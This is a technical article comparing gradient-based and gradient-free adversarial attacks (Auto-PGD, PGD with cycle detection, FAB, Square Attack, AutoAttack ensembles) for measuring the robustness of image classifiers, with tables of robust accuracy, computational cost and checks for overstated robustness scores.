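The larger test, also used for the earlier comparison of losses, covered 43 networks with l-infinity defences. Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD each got five restarts of 100 iterations. The PGD versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The strongest PGD version overall used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Networks where Auto-PGD beat or tied all six versions | Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | Average robust accuracy, best single PGD version |
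|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% |

With cross-entropy, two of the 32 are ties, both on networks by Atzmon and colleagues.

The average gain is larger than the typical gain. With cross-entropy, average robust accuracy is 0.84 points lower under Auto-PGD than under the best single version, but the median difference is 0.25 points. The network by Mustafa and colleagues accounts for about a quarter of the average gain, because its robust accuracy fell from 13.33% to 4.48%. On the more typical network by Carmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 61.47% under Auto-PGD and 61.79% under PGD.

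The best version of PGD also varied from network to network. Running all six with cross-entropy and keeping the lowest score for each network would give an average of 53.64%, slightly lower than Auto-PGD's, but would take six times the computation. The main benefit of adapting the step size is therefore that one run does about as well as a search over several fixed settings.

### Why a step of 2ε sometimes wins

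With the cross-entropy loss, PGD beat Auto-PGD on 11 networks, and its best step size was 2ε on nine of them. With the margin loss, PGD won on six networks, and 2ε was the best step size on all six. But on most other networks, 2ε was clearly worse than the smaller step sizes.

Without momentum, steps of 2ε move the search from corner to corner of the box, and the signs of the gradient at each corner determine the next corner. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search. They think these defences probably distort the loss so much that small steps along the gradient no longer help, while jumps between distant corners at least test many different images.

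Only six of the 11 losses with cross-entropy exceed 0.1 points. The table gives the robust accuracy of these six networks, with AutoAttack's result for comparison.

| Network | PGD, 2ε | PGD with momentum, 2ε | Auto-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 57.31% | 61.15% | 62.03% | 36.64% |
| Zhang and Xu | 62.52% | 68.88% | 69.36% | 36.45% |
| Kim and Wang | 51.29% | 54.17% | 54.80% | 34.22% |
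| Wang and Zhang, first network | 54.96% | 56.89% | 57.19% | 29.35% |
| Wang and Zhang, second network | 61.03% | 67.71% | 67.77% | 26.93% |
| Taghanaki and colleagues (MNIST) | 20.23% | 20.43% | 23.83% | 0.00% |

On the five CIFAR-10 networks, momentum seems to explain most of why Auto-PGD is a weaker attack than PGD. Adding momentum to PGD at the same step size raises robust accuracy by 1.9 to 6.7 points, to within a point of the higher accuracy under Auto-PGD. This fits how momentum works, since it lets pixels stop inside the box, which shortens the jumps. On the MNIST network, momentum makes little difference.

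None of these cross-entropy scores is a good estimate of robustness. Even the lowest is 17 to 34 points above AutoAttack's figure.

### What restarts add

Five restarts take five times as much computation as a single run, so the gain should justify it. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD using cross-entropy with one run and with five restarts on 25 CIFAR-10 networks at epsilon 8/255. The four extra runs lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.30 percentage points, and by 0.27 points on the Carmon network, from 61.74% to 61.47%.

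Restarts lowered the robust accuracy of seven networks by much more, between 1.8 and 3.9 points. For all seven, AutoAttack later gave a robust accuracy more than 20 points below the published figure. A large drop from restarts is therefore a reason to doubt even the lowered score.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) compared one Auto-PGD run of 100 iterations with five runs of 200 iterations each, using the DLR loss on 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Using ten times as many iterations made only a marginal difference, except on a network by Jin and Rinard, where the attack's success rate rose by 8.9 points.

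Changing the search direction is a better use of computation. The conjugate gradient attack in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* takes about as long per iteration as Auto-PGD, and one run of it did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD on about three quarters of 64 robust networks.

### Stopping PGD when it repeats itself

The case for a fixed step size is that it can save computation in a way Auto-PGD can't. PGD with a fixed step often falls into an exact cycle, as in the earlier one-variable example, and stopping it there doesn't change the result.

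These cycles usually form on the surface of the box. Suppose two pixels can each change by up to 8 levels, the step is 2 levels, and the loss is highest where the first pixel has changed by 11 and the second by 5. That point is outside the box. The search moves as follows:

| Iteration | Change to the two pixels | Signs of the slopes there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | +, + |
| 1 | 2, 2 | +, + |
| 2 | 4, 4 | +, + |
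| 3 | 6, 6 | +, − |
| 4 | 8, 4 | +, + |
| 5 | 8, 6 | +, − |
| 6 | 8, 4 | +, + |

The first pixel stays at its limit of 8, because each step takes it past 8 and the projection returns it. The second alternates between 4 and 6. At iteration 6, the search is back where it was at iteration 4, so the other 994 steps of a 1,000-iteration run would find nothing new.

Once this search enters a cycle, it will fail, but the image may still be vulnerable. In the example, the loss inside the box is highest at 8 and 5, which the search never visits because its steps are too long. Auto-PGD could get there by halving its step.

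Doldo and colleagues' attack starts at the unaltered image, takes steps of ε/4, and makes two checks after each step:

1. If the network misclassifies the new image, stop and count a success.
2. If the search has visited the image before, stop and count a failure.

Storing every visited image would take too much memory, so the attack stores a short fingerprint of each. It multiplies the changes by a fixed list of random numbers, adds up the products and hashes the sum.

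Doldo and colleagues tested cycle detection on 12 networks from RobustBench, with at most 1,000 iterations per image. It did not change robust accuracy on any of them. It cut the number of iterations by 90% to 92% on four of the five ImageNet networks and by 42% on the fifth. The reduction was 95% to 96% on two CIFAR-10 networks and two CIFAR-100 networks, and 46% on the Carmon network. On the other two CIFAR-100 networks, the search rarely repeated itself within 1,000 iterations, so the reduction was less than 2%.

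The baseline in this comparison already stopped at the first misclassification, so the savings come from cycle detection alone. Time savings were usually close to iteration savings, but were only 35% on the Carmon network.

Images that PGD can break usually break within a few iterations, with a median of three on 11 of the 12 networks and two on the other. Each step is a quarter of epsilon, so an image that breaks at the third step has changed by at most three quarters of the permitted amount. Because these images break so early, nearly all the computation goes into images that the attack never breaks. With cycle detection, PGD averaged 24 to 69 iterations per image on eight of the networks, fewer than the 100 in a single run of Auto-PGD.

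Doldo and colleagues also point out that the 2020 comparison wasn't entirely fair to PGD. Croce and Hein's PGD kept repeating any cycle it entered, when it could have detected the cycle and spent its remaining iterations on a new random start. The objection is valid, but the effect seems small. In Doldo and colleagues' tests with 500 iterations, restarting after each cycle lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points, and raised it very slightly on two networks.

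### The claim that PGD often beats Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues go further and write that "PGD alone is often a more powerful attack than APGD". They compared the two on seven networks, giving each attack up to 500 iterations per image. Auto-PGD used cross-entropy and divided its iterations among five random starts, while PGD ran once, with cycle detection. The last column compares how many iterations each attack ran on the images it failed to break.

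| Network | Auto-PGD | PGD | PGD's iterations as a share of Auto-PGD's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm, CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | 79% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 8% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 7% |
| Improving_trades, CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | 78% |
| Carmon 2019, CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 62% |
| XCiT-L12, CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 7% |
| R18_ddpm, CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | 7% |

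The claim depends mainly on four networks where Auto-PGD scores 7 to 11 points higher. On the other three, the attacks differ by at most 1.2 points, and Auto-PGD is stronger on two of them.

Gaps this large don't match the earlier results. In 2020, PGD beat Auto-PGD by several points on some networks, but nearly always with a step of 2ε. With cross-entropy loss and a step of ε/4, the size Doldo and colleagues used, PGD beat Auto-PGD by more than 0.03 points on only one of the 43 networks, the MNIST network by Taghanaki and colleagues.

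### The discrepancy on the Carmon 2019 network

The Carmon network allows a direct check, because three groups have attacked it with Auto-PGD using cross-entropy at epsilon 8/255.

| Source | Attack | Iterations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | Auto-PGD | 1 run of 100 | 61.74% |
| Schwinn and colleagues | Auto-PGD | 1 run of 100 | 61.73% |
| Croce and Hein | Auto-PGD | 5 runs of 100 | 61.47% |
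| Doldo and colleagues | Auto-PGD | 500 over 5 starts | 69.35% |
| Croce and Hein | PGD, step ε/4 | 5 runs of 100 | 61.86% |
| Doldo and colleagues | PGD, step ε/4 | 1 run of up to 500 | 62.02% |

The PGD scores agree to within 0.2 points, but Doldo and colleagues' Auto-PGD score of 69.35% is almost 8 points higher than Croce and Hein's with the same total budget. It is also higher than the 66.63% that Croce and Hein measured with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Doldo and colleagues' score is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it is very weak evidence of how strong Auto-PGD is.

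Several simple explanations don't work. Both groups report a clean accuracy of 89.69% for the network, and their PGD results match, so they almost certainly attacked the same model. Doldo and colleagues' iteration count corresponds to 500 iterations on each of 6,935 unbroken images, or 69.35% of the 10,000-image test set, so they didn't use a smaller sample. They say they ran AutoAttack's own implementation, so the default of 10 steps in torchattacks isn't the cause. The choice of cross-entropy isn't the cause either, because the other groups used it too.

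This suggests a problem with the Auto-PGD runs themselves, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to identify it. The conference page for Doldo and colleagues' paper has no code either.

The problem doesn't affect every network. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) attacked a CIFAR-100 WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean accuracy, the same as the one in Doldo and colleagues' table. One run of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 48.12%, close to Doldo and colleagues' 48.41%.

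The other three networks with large gaps need a new Auto-PGD run before they can count as evidence for either attack. Until then, the 2020 comparison is the better guide to the attacks' relative strength. The discrepancy doesn't weaken Doldo and colleagues' results on cycle detection, which don't depend on the Auto-PGD scores.

### Choosing between the two

An evaluator whose score will be compared with others' should use Auto-PGD with at least 100 iterations per run. No single fixed setting did as well on average in the 2020 tests. With spare computation, the evaluator should add a second loss before adding restarts. On the WideResNet-70-16, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured robust accuracy of 48.12% with cross-entropy and 42.70% with targeted DLR, a difference many times larger than restarts usually make.

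PGD with cycle detection and a step of ε/4 is a good choice for frequent checks during development and for large datasets. On four of the five ImageNet networks, it came within 1 point of the robust accuracy that RobustBench reports from its ensemble, which takes more compute. It is less reliable on smaller images, where the gap was up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100.

The two attacks also work well in sequence, with PGD first removing the images that break easily and Auto-PGD attacking only the rest. On R18_ddpm, PGD with cycle detection took about 216,000 iterations and left 5,961 images unbroken. Running Auto-PGD on those for 100 iterations each would bring the total to about 812,000. Running Auto-PGD alone on all 8,353 correctly classified images would take about 835,000, so the PGD pass doesn't increase the total and can only lower the final score. On networks where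 cycles are rare, limiting PGD to 100 iterations per image keeps it from taking more iterations than Auto-PGD would on the same images.

If PGD's robust accuracy is more than a point below Auto-PGD's, the evaluator should keep the lower score and look for the cause, starting with the Auto-PGD setup. A single 100-iteration Auto-PGD run with cross-entropy on the public Carmon network should give about 61.7%. If it does, gradient masking in the network under test is the more likely cause, and the evaluator should next try the DLR loss, PGD with a step of 2ε and no momentum, and Square Attack.

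## Comparing and combining Auto-PGD with other attacks

Auto-PGD needs useful gradients and searches at one fixed epsilon. An image that survives it may still be misclassified under an attack that works differently, so evaluators usually run several attacks and count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. The standard combination, AutoAttack, combines Auto-PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which makes random changes without using gradients.

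### FAB and the smallest successful change

Auto-PGD looks for a perturbation within a chosen epsilon that makes the network misclassify an image, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that does so. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced one such attack, FAB, which searches along the decision boundary, the surface where the network's prediction changes.

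At each iteration, FAB treats the network as linear around the current image. The boundary between the correct class k and another class t is then flat, and its l-infinity distance from the current image is

distance = |zₜ − zₖ| / ‖∇zₜ − ∇zₖ‖₁

FAB picks the class with the nearest boundary and computes the closest point on it that keeps every pixel valid.

FAB takes a single step on the three-pixel linear network from the first section. The correct class leads by 2.0, and the pixels change that lead by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 per level. If the pixels had no limits, moving all three by 5.7 levels would remove the lead. But the second pixel starts at 3, so it can fall by only 3 levels, which removes 0.15. The other two have to remove the remaining 1.85, so they move by 1.85/0.30 = 6.2 levels. One FAB run shows that this input is robust at an epsilon of 6 levels and not at 7, whereas Auto-PGD would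 need a separate run for each epsilon.

On a deep network the boundary curves, so FAB repeats the step. Let δ be the move from the current image x to the flat boundary, and δ₀ the move from the original image x₀ to the same boundary. The next image is

xₙₑₓₜ = (1 − α) · (x + η·δ) + α · (x₀ + η·δ₀)

clipped to the valid pixel range. The weight α is ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), up to a fixed maximum. It pulls the search towards the original image, because the aim is a small change and not just any error. The factor η is at least 1 and makes the step overshoot slightly, which helps it cross the real boundary.

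Whenever the network misclassifies the new image, FAB moves a tenth of the way back to the original and continues from there. It stores the misclassified image if it is the closest to the original so far. After the last iteration, FAB uses three forward passes to search the line between the closest stored image and the original for a misclassified image that is even closer.

FAB has no step size to choose, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result, because the constant cancels in the distance formula. But it still needs informative gradients. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, which has a discontinuous output, FAB left the accuracy at 79.28%, the same as its accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

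The untargeted version also needs the gradient of every class's logit, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers the boundary with one wrong class at a time. Outside MNIST, this version gave lower robust accuracy in 29 of 32 comparisons.

### Square Attack and random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients. It needs only the network's class scores, so it runs only forward passes.

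Under the l-infinity norm, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, whose colour values differ from the original by +ε or −ε at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to such stripes. Each iteration then takes four steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position.
2. For each of the three colours, add either 2ε or −2ε to the whole square.
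3. Clip the result to the allowed set, which returns most values to +ε or −ε from the original.
4. Run the network, and keep the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest wrong class.

The search therefore stays at the corners of the box, where successful l-infinity changes usually lie. It stops at the first error.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as the step size shrinks in a gradient attack, but the schedule doesn't adapt to the attack's progress as Auto-PGD does at its checkpoints. In AutoAttack, the squares start at 80% of the image's area, or 29 by 29 pixels for a CIFAR-10 image. The area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 iterations, so the last squares measure 4 by 4.

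Zero gradients don't hinder this search. On the rounding network from the first section, where PGD never leaves its starting point, shifting a pixel by 16 levels always moves it across a rounding threshold, so the scores can change.

Random search is efficient for a gradient-free attack. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues' Square Attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer passes than the best earlier gradient-free l-infinity attack. But random search is usually weaker than a gradient attack against ordinary robust networks. On the Carmon network, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR reduced robust accuracy to 59.54%, 7 points lower than Square Attack did.

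### What AutoAttack runs and what it costs

Croce and Hein combined these two attacks with two forms of Auto-PGD. The table shows the number of passes for an image that survives every attack. An Auto-PGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass. A FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and each FAB run adds three forward passes for the final search.

| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
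|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 of 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 of 100 iterations | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 1 of 5,000 iterations | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

Square Attack accounts for about half of the 9,727 passes, and the cross-entropy run for 2%.

Measured numbers of passes agree with this count. In the 2025 conference paper *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues recorded an average of 5,344 forward and 1,322 backward passes per test image on a network with a robust accuracy of 67.73%. The averages would be 5,301 and 1,287 if the surviving images took the full number of passes and the other images took none. The small difference comes from passes on images that break along the way.

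AutoAttack needs far less computation on a weak network, because it drops an image once an attack has broken it. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports 183 to 195 passes per image on three CIFAR-10 networks with an l-infinity robust accuracy of zero, roughly as many as the first Auto-PGD run takes. By contrast, Pan and colleagues needed 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor for the two top-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench.

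### The worst-case rule

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than under the strongest single attack whenever a weaker attack breaks an image that the strongest one missed.

Combining attacks can give a lower robust accuracy than any single attack, as it did for a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang. The network's robust accuracy was 59.09% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 33.61% under Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, 31.19% under FAB and 64.22% under Square Attack, but 29.35% under all four combined. FAB was the strongest single attack, and the other three broke another 184 of the 10,000 test images.

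On most networks, combining the attacks adds very little to targeted DLR alone. Across the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at epsilon 8/255, adding the other three attacks lowered robust accuracy by a median of 0.03 points, and by more than 1 point on only four networks. On the Carmon network, the other three attacks broke only one more image. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, most of the ensemble's computation is useful only in unusual cases.

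### The 2020 evaluation

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 with l-infinity defences and 6 with l2 defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8.

The exception was a network by Qin and colleagues, for which AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 52.84%, slightly above the 52.81% reported in their paper. The original evaluation used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. This took about 72,000 passes for each image that withstood every restart, more than seven times AutoAttack's maximum.

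No single attack was reliable on every network. The table compares each attack in the ensemble with the published figures and gives its largest shortfall, which is the most by which its robust accuracy exceeded that of the best individual attack on the same network.

| Attack | Networks where it beat the published figure | Largest shortfall reported | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | under 12 points | Xiao and colleagues |
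| FAB, targeted | 39 of 49 | 59 points | Xiao and colleagues |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points | Pang and colleagues (2020) |
| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 70 points | Chan and colleagues |

The figure for Square Attack is too low. The paper's appendix lists a network by Pang and colleagues (2019) on which Square Attack left 88.55% of the images correctly classified and targeted DLR left 0.01%. With that network included, Square Attack's worst failure is about as bad as cross-entropy's, and targeted DLR is the only member that was never far from the best.

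Square Attack gave the best result, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST networks. It was also the strongest attack on the discontinuous network by Xiao and colleagues, where it reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for targeted DLR. Combining all of AutoAttack's attacks reduced it to 18.50%, which was still a large overestimate. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 iterations and ten restarts on 500 images, robust accuracy fell to 8.0%. A network on which Square Attack beats the gradient attacks therefore needs a longer random search than AutoAttack's.

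### Comparing attacks at an equal budget

The AutoAttack results compare attacks that use very different amounts of computation, at one epsilon per network. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares 102 implementations of about twenty gradient attacks more fairly. It allows each attack a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

A wrapper around the network counts the passes used on each image and enforces the limit without changes to any attack's code. Once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack stops making progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful change to the image, because many implementations return only the last one.

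A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, while Auto-PGD returns success or failure at one epsilon. To get a distance from Auto-PGD, Cinà and colleagues ran it ten times with different epsilons. Under the l-infinity norm, the search starts at an epsilon of 1/255 and doubles it until the attack succeeds, or halves it until the attack fails. It then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the largest epsilon that failed and the smallest that succeeded.

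Suppose the attack always succeeds on an image above 5.3 levels and never below. The search tries 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125 levels and returns the last value. Each of the ten runs gets 200 passes, enough for the standard 100 iterations of Auto-PGD.

The distances give a curve of robust accuracy against epsilon, and a stronger attack has less area under its curve. As a reference, Cinà and colleagues built a best curve from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. An attack's optimality is

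optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the epsilon at which the best curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve from 0 to ε₀. The value is 1 for an attack that matches the best curve and 0 for one that never succeeds within ε₀.

For example, if two correctly classified images have best distances of 4 and 8 levels, the best curve stays at 1 up to 4 levels and at 0.5 from there to 8, so its area is 6. An attack that finds distances of 6 and 8 has an area of 7, so its optimality is (8 − 7)/(8 − 6), or 50%.

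Because the reference is built from the tested attacks, a score near 100% means only that no other tested attack did much better. The true minimum distances may still be smaller.

### Where Auto-PGD ranks

Cinà and colleagues averaged optimality over five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. The table gives the ranks and scores of the best untargeted and best targeted implementations of Auto-PGD.

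| Norm | Dataset | Untargeted | Targeted | Top attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 2nd, 97.5% | 1st, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, targeted |
| l-infinity | ImageNet | 5th, 97.0% | 1st, 99.2% | Auto-PGD, targeted |
| l2 | CIFAR-10 | 2nd, 92.9% | 3rd, 92.2% | DDN |
| l2 | ImageNet | 5th, 95.9% | 2nd, 98.1% | DDN |
| l1 | CIFAR-10 | 2nd, 90.9% | 4th, 85.4% | PDPGD |
| l1 | ImageNet | 1st, 98.0% | 3rd, 94.8% | Auto-PGD, untargeted |

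DDN and PDPGD are minimum-norm attacks, so they can use all 2,000 passes on one search. Auto-PGD divided its passes among ten epsilons and still came first or second for every norm it was tested on. The benchmark has no version of Auto-PGD for the l0 norm, which counts how many numbers change, and a minimum-norm attack called σ-zero came first there. FAB didn't reach the top five for any norm, so its value in AutoAttack comes from breaking images that the other attacks don't, rather than from its average strength.

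The search over epsilons is slow. On ImageNet under the l1 norm, Auto-PGD took about 1,086 seconds and scored 98.0%, while PDPGD took 339 seconds and scored 97.3%. An evaluator who needs the whole curve may prefer a minimum-norm attack, but Auto-PGD needs no search to give a score at one epsilon.

### One attack in several libraries

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks. Under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of starting each run from five random points instead of one, which used up the allotted passes before the search could reach the smaller epsilons. The gap therefore reflects the shared limit on passes, and ART's version needn't be this weak at a single epsilon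 with enough computation.

On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% under the l2 norm and 39.1% under l-infinity, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The search over epsilons is a more likely cause of this gap than the choice of loss. The search requires each image in a batch to have its own epsilon, which only AdvLib allows. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original code uses cross-entropy. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, because the two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10 and Xie and colleagues found cross-entropy stronger than DLR on most ImageNet networks.

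Some versions of FAB also compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. This takes two backward passes where one would do, which weakens the attack at a fixed budget. Evaluators should therefore report the library, its version and every default setting along with the score.

### Faster attacks at a fixed epsilon

Scionis and colleagues describe two early attempts to match AutoAttack with less computation. Adaptive Auto Attack (2022) tunes the attack's settings automatically, and AutoAE (2023) builds an ensemble step by step, choosing how many iterations to give each attack. Pan and colleagues considered both speedups insufficient.

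The constraint relaxation attack temporarily lets the search leave the allowed set, like the l1 version of Auto-PGD, but the search leaves and re-enters repeatedly. The step size starts at ε/2 and halves every 30 iterations. For the first ten iterations of each 30-iteration period, the limit on the change is ε plus the current step size. With an ε of 8 levels, the limit starts at 12 levels in the first period, returns to 8, and tightens to 4 for one iteration to move the search off the boundary of the allowed set. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to ε and checks whether the network misclassifies it, so every success is within the true limit.

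On 95 of 105 RobustBench networks, this attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack. It used on average 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes. The gain in strength is small, with a median of about 0.1 points on the 30 CIFAR-10 networks that Pan and colleagues list.

Constraint relaxation and AutoAttack break nearly the same images. On one network, constraint relaxation broke all the images that AutoAttack did and 18 more. Pan and colleagues then ran AutoAttack on those 18 with 100 different random seeds, and 10 of the images withstood every run.

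Most of the attack's speed seems to come from parts of its design other than relaxing the limit. It stops at the first error, tries only a few target classes, restarts only on images that are close to being misclassified and has no random search. Without the relaxation, robust accuracy on the three strongest CIFAR-10 networks was 73.71%, 72.12% and 71.61%, almost identical to AutoAttack's 73.71%, 72.08% and 71.59%.

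The stated settings don't fully explain the reported number of backward passes, however. Pan and colleagues report an average of 62 passes per test image on the network with a robust accuracy of 67.55%. If each surviving image took the full 150 iterations for even one target class, the average would be at least 101. The released code presumably gives up earlier on some images, so an evaluator should count the passes before relying on the published speed.

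Another option is to change the direction of Auto-PGD's steps, as the conjugate gradient attack described earlier does. That attack needs about as much computation per iteration as Auto-PGD and is often stronger. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* reports that the attack's search points move further between iterations than Auto-PGD's, which may help it leave poor regions of the loss.

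None of these attacks replaces Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, for testing a new defence. The constraint relaxation attack and the conjugate gradient attack both follow gradients, and most networks in RobustBench have useful gradients.

### Ensembles that cover every epsilon

Unlike AutoAttack, the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built consist entirely of minimum-norm attacks. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added whichever block of passes improved average optimality the most per pass. They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

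One component is a minimum-norm form of Auto-PGD. It keeps Auto-PGD's updates but gives each image its own radius, which shrinks after a success and grows after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. One run can therefore replace the ten in AttackBench's search. This attack receives 3,200 passes in the 4,000-pass l-infinity ensemble.

The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack at the usual epsilons on the 13 test networks.

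| Norm | Networks where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| l2 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| l-infinity | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

None of the 13 networks was trained specifically against l2 attacks, which may explain why the l2 result seems to conflict with AutoAttack's good record under that norm. The four networks that had such training were among the 17 used to build the ensembles, and on those four the two methods agreed to within 0.1 points. AutoAttack's l2 scores therefore seem reliable for networks with l2 defences and less reliable for networks trained against something else. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network trained against l-infinity attacks, where AutoAttack measured 20.3% and the ensemble 15.5%.

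For a single l-infinity score, AutoAttack remains the better choice. It was slightly stronger on average and never took more than 6,691 passes per image on these networks, while a minimum-norm ensemble uses its full budget of passes even on images where an attack succeeds immediately. The ensembles are worth the extra computation when the evaluator needs the full curve of robust accuracy against epsilon, because AutoAttack would have to run again at every epsilon. They contain no gradient-free attack, and Scionis and colleagues warn that they don't faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients.

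### Running the attacks in order of cost

The worst-case rule gives the same score whatever the order, apart from random variation, so the evaluator can put the cheapest attack first and pass on only the images that survive:

1. Classify the unaltered images and remove those that the network gets wrong.
2. Run Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 100 iterations.
3. Run Auto-PGD with targeted DLR on the survivors, and remove broken images after each target class.
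4. Run targeted FAB in the same way.
5. Run Square Attack for 5,000 iterations, stopping on each image at the first error.

The table applies this order to two CIFAR-10 networks on 10,000 test images, using Croce and Hein's results. The counts for the last two attacks are upper limits, because the individual scores don't show how much the sets of images broken by each attack overlap.

| Attack | Passes per image | Images left, Carmon | Images left, Mustafa |
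|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 200 | 8,969 | 8,916 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 1,800 | 6,174 | 816 |
| FAB, targeted | 2,727 | 5,954 | 113 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,954 | 71 |

On the weak network by Mustafa and colleagues, the whole evaluation takes at most 3.9 million passes. Starting with Square Attack would take at least 17 million, because it fails on 3,391 images.

On the Carmon network, the order of the attacks hardly affects the amount of computation. The total is about 59 million passes, and 98% of them go to the 5,953 images that survive all four attacks and each need 9,727 passes in any order. Only leaving out attacks would reduce the total much. Stopping after targeted DLR would take 22% of the computation and give a score at most 0.01 points higher. This is sensible while a network is still in development, provided that the final score comes from all four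 attacks.

An evaluator can also stop early when comparing a new network with an established one. Further attacks can only lower the new network's score, so once it is below the established network's final score on the same images and at the same epsilon, the remaining attacks can't reverse the ranking of the measured scores. Scionis and colleagues use this rule with their least compute-intensive ensemble. The rule assumes that the established network's score is close to its true robustness, so that network should have gone through the full set of attacks first.

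## Recognising an overstated robustness score

A high robust accuracy can mean that the network is robust or that the attack isn't working. Running several attacks makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they may all fail for the same reason. An evaluator can test the attack with a few comparisons whose results are predictable if the attack works. Most of these comparisons come from the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues, who warn that a completely ineffective defence can pass all of them.

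### Five checks, cheapest first

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on about ten correctly classified images and count the entries that are exactly zero. There should be few.
2. On the same images, raise epsilon in steps until it covers the whole pixel range. Robust accuracy should never rise, and it should end near zero.
3. Run the attack on the full test set with twice as many iterations. The score should hardly change.
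4. Run Square Attack. It should break fewer images than the gradient attack does, and very few that the gradient attack missed.
5. Run PGD without momentum at a step size of 2ε. It should do worse than Auto-PGD.

The first check finds saturated outputs and components that pass no gradient back. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a network trained with defensive distillation, which saturates the last layer. On 100 test images, Auto-PGD measured a robust accuracy of 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. Their automatic version of this check reports a problem only if the whole gradient is zero or can't be computed. Counting the zero entries is more sensitive, because a gradient with only a few nonzero entries would pass their test but still guide the attack poorly.

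The second check can show that an attack is failing without identifying the cause. With pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, an epsilon of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any image into the same plain grey. No network can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten balanced classes, so a higher score under attack means the attack is failing.

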